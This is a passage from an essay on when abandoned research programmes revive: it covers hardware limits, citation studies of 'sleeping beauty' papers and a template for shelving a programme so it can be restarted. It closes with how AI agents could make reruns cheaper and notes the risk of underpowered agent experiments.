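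Any failing team can blame its hardware, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different machines. A fair test is to compare methods at a small scale, where hardware hardly matters. Neural networks passed this test in 1995, when they read digits at least as well as rival methods.

Hooker suggests that the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better, is a more recent example of an idea held back by hardware. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one word at a time, because today's chips favour transformers, the standard design for language models.

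Designing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years, by Hooker's figures, so few teams can change the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) instead advises researchers to write algorithms for machines they expect to exist, before those machines are widely available. To do this, researchers have to predict when the hardware will arrive rather than just complain about what they have.

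### How often abandoned ideas return

Neural networks are famous because they came back, and nobody keeps a list of abandoned ideas that never did. The closest substitute is research on papers that scientists ignored for years and then began to cite.

In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues gave each of 22 million papers a "beauty coefficient". They drew a straight line on a graph of the paper's yearly citations, from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year in between, they divided the gap between the line and the actual citations by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none, and then added up the results. A paper whose citations rise by the same number every year scores 0. One with no citations until the twentieth year after publication, when it gets 40, scores 380, which would put it in the top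 1,000.

The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on how substances in solution stick to surfaces, which was little cited until 2002. The runner-up, a 1958 paper on a way to make graphite oxide, was little cited until 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene, when chemists wanted ways to produce it. The renewed interest usually came from other disciplines, which supplied at least three-quarters of the citations for about 80% of the top 1,000 papers.

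Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, because the scores form a continuous range with no gap between sleepers and ordinary papers. Glänzel and Garfield (2004) had concluded the opposite in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*. Among about 450,000 papers from 1980, they found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000, that were rarely cited for five years and highly cited over the next fifteen. The two findings are compatible, since there can be many mild cases of delayed recognition and very few extreme ones.

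The rate of 1.3 in 10,000 understates a neglected paper's chances, because it is calculated over all papers, including those that succeeded at once. If a third of the 450,000 were neglected at first, the rate among them was about 4 in 10,000. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that the probability of waking from a deep sleep falls steeply with time. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Cressey (2015), in *‘Sleeping beauty’ papers slumber for decades*, that a paper with no citations after ten years would probably never have any.

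These figures suggest that a typical neglected idea stays neglected, but they don't measure how often research programmes return. A programme has many papers, and people usually abandon it after trying it, whereas a sleeping paper may never have been tried.

A researcher who defends a failing programme by pointing to the revival of neural networks offers hardly any evidence that it will recover too. Suppose a science has abandoned 1,000 approaches, and each has either a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning. At least one revival is almost certain at the higher rate and has a 63% chance at the lower rate. Learning that at least one approach has returned therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by only about 1.6.

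### Shelving a programme so that it can restart

If most abandoned ideas never return and nobody can predict which will, a team should make its work easy to restart. Charles Babbage's plans for a programmable computer had no such provision. Nobody took them up when he died in 1871, and engineers had to rediscover the main ideas a century after he had them.

Neural networks were luckier, partly because some of the skills survived in other fields, though nobody had planned this. Widrow's learning rule went into telephone modems and echo cancellers, and he returned as a leading figure when neural networks revived. During the 1970s others kept related work going in neuroscience and psychology, especially in Europe and Japan.

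Suppose the imaginary team's fifth version fails and the team shelves the programme. Its record might look like this:

| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Suspected obstacle | All five versions used a model of the same size, which may have had too few spare weights to hold new facts |
| What to keep | The code, data and results of all five versions, and a script that runs the whole test on a new model |
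| Trigger | A test in a model ten times as large costs less than 4% of what success would be worth |
| Who checks | The judge who scored the fifth version, every January |
| Rerun | The fifth version, unchanged except for the size of the model, with the same threshold of 3 percentage points |
| If it fails | Lower the trigger to 2.8% |

The fifth failure barely changes the team's earlier estimate that a version in a larger model has a 4% chance of working. If the test in the larger model also fails, the team's confidence in the idea drops from 13% to 9%, and the next test has to use even fewer resources.

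The trigger for restarting should depend on something that other people publish, such as the price of computing, the size of a dataset or the release of a new model. A trigger such as "when the time is right" would let supporters restart whenever they missed the work. The rerun should also be small and almost unchanged from the original. The team will want to improve its method at the same time, but then it will not know whether the new method or the new conditions changed the result.

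Old code often stops working within a few years as the software around it changes, so whoever checks the trigger should also run the script on a small model. This takes a day's work each year, far less than keeping a minority of researchers on the programme, though it does not keep anyone's skills fresh.

### When AI makes another attempt cheaper

A fall in the cost of research is a reason to reconsider a shelved programme, even if nothing has changed in its field. Suppose a rerun would cost 70 in researchers' time and 30 in computing, and the belief threshold is 10%. If AI agents do the researchers' part for a tenth of the price, the total falls from 100 to 37 and the threshold to 3.7%. An idea with a 6% chance of success would then be worth testing again.

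The best examples so far come from mathematics and computing theory. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and nobody had improved on it for this case in 56 years. AI systems also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, working on a question that most specialists had stopped asking.

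In both cases a computer could check the answer, so the many failed attempts did no harm. Reopening an experimental programme is harder, because a rerun may fail only because the agent ran it badly. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped promising ideas after experiments too small to detect success. A team that gives its shelved programme to such an agent could easily add another false null result to the record. It should check the agent's code and the statistical power of the agent's test as carefully as its own.
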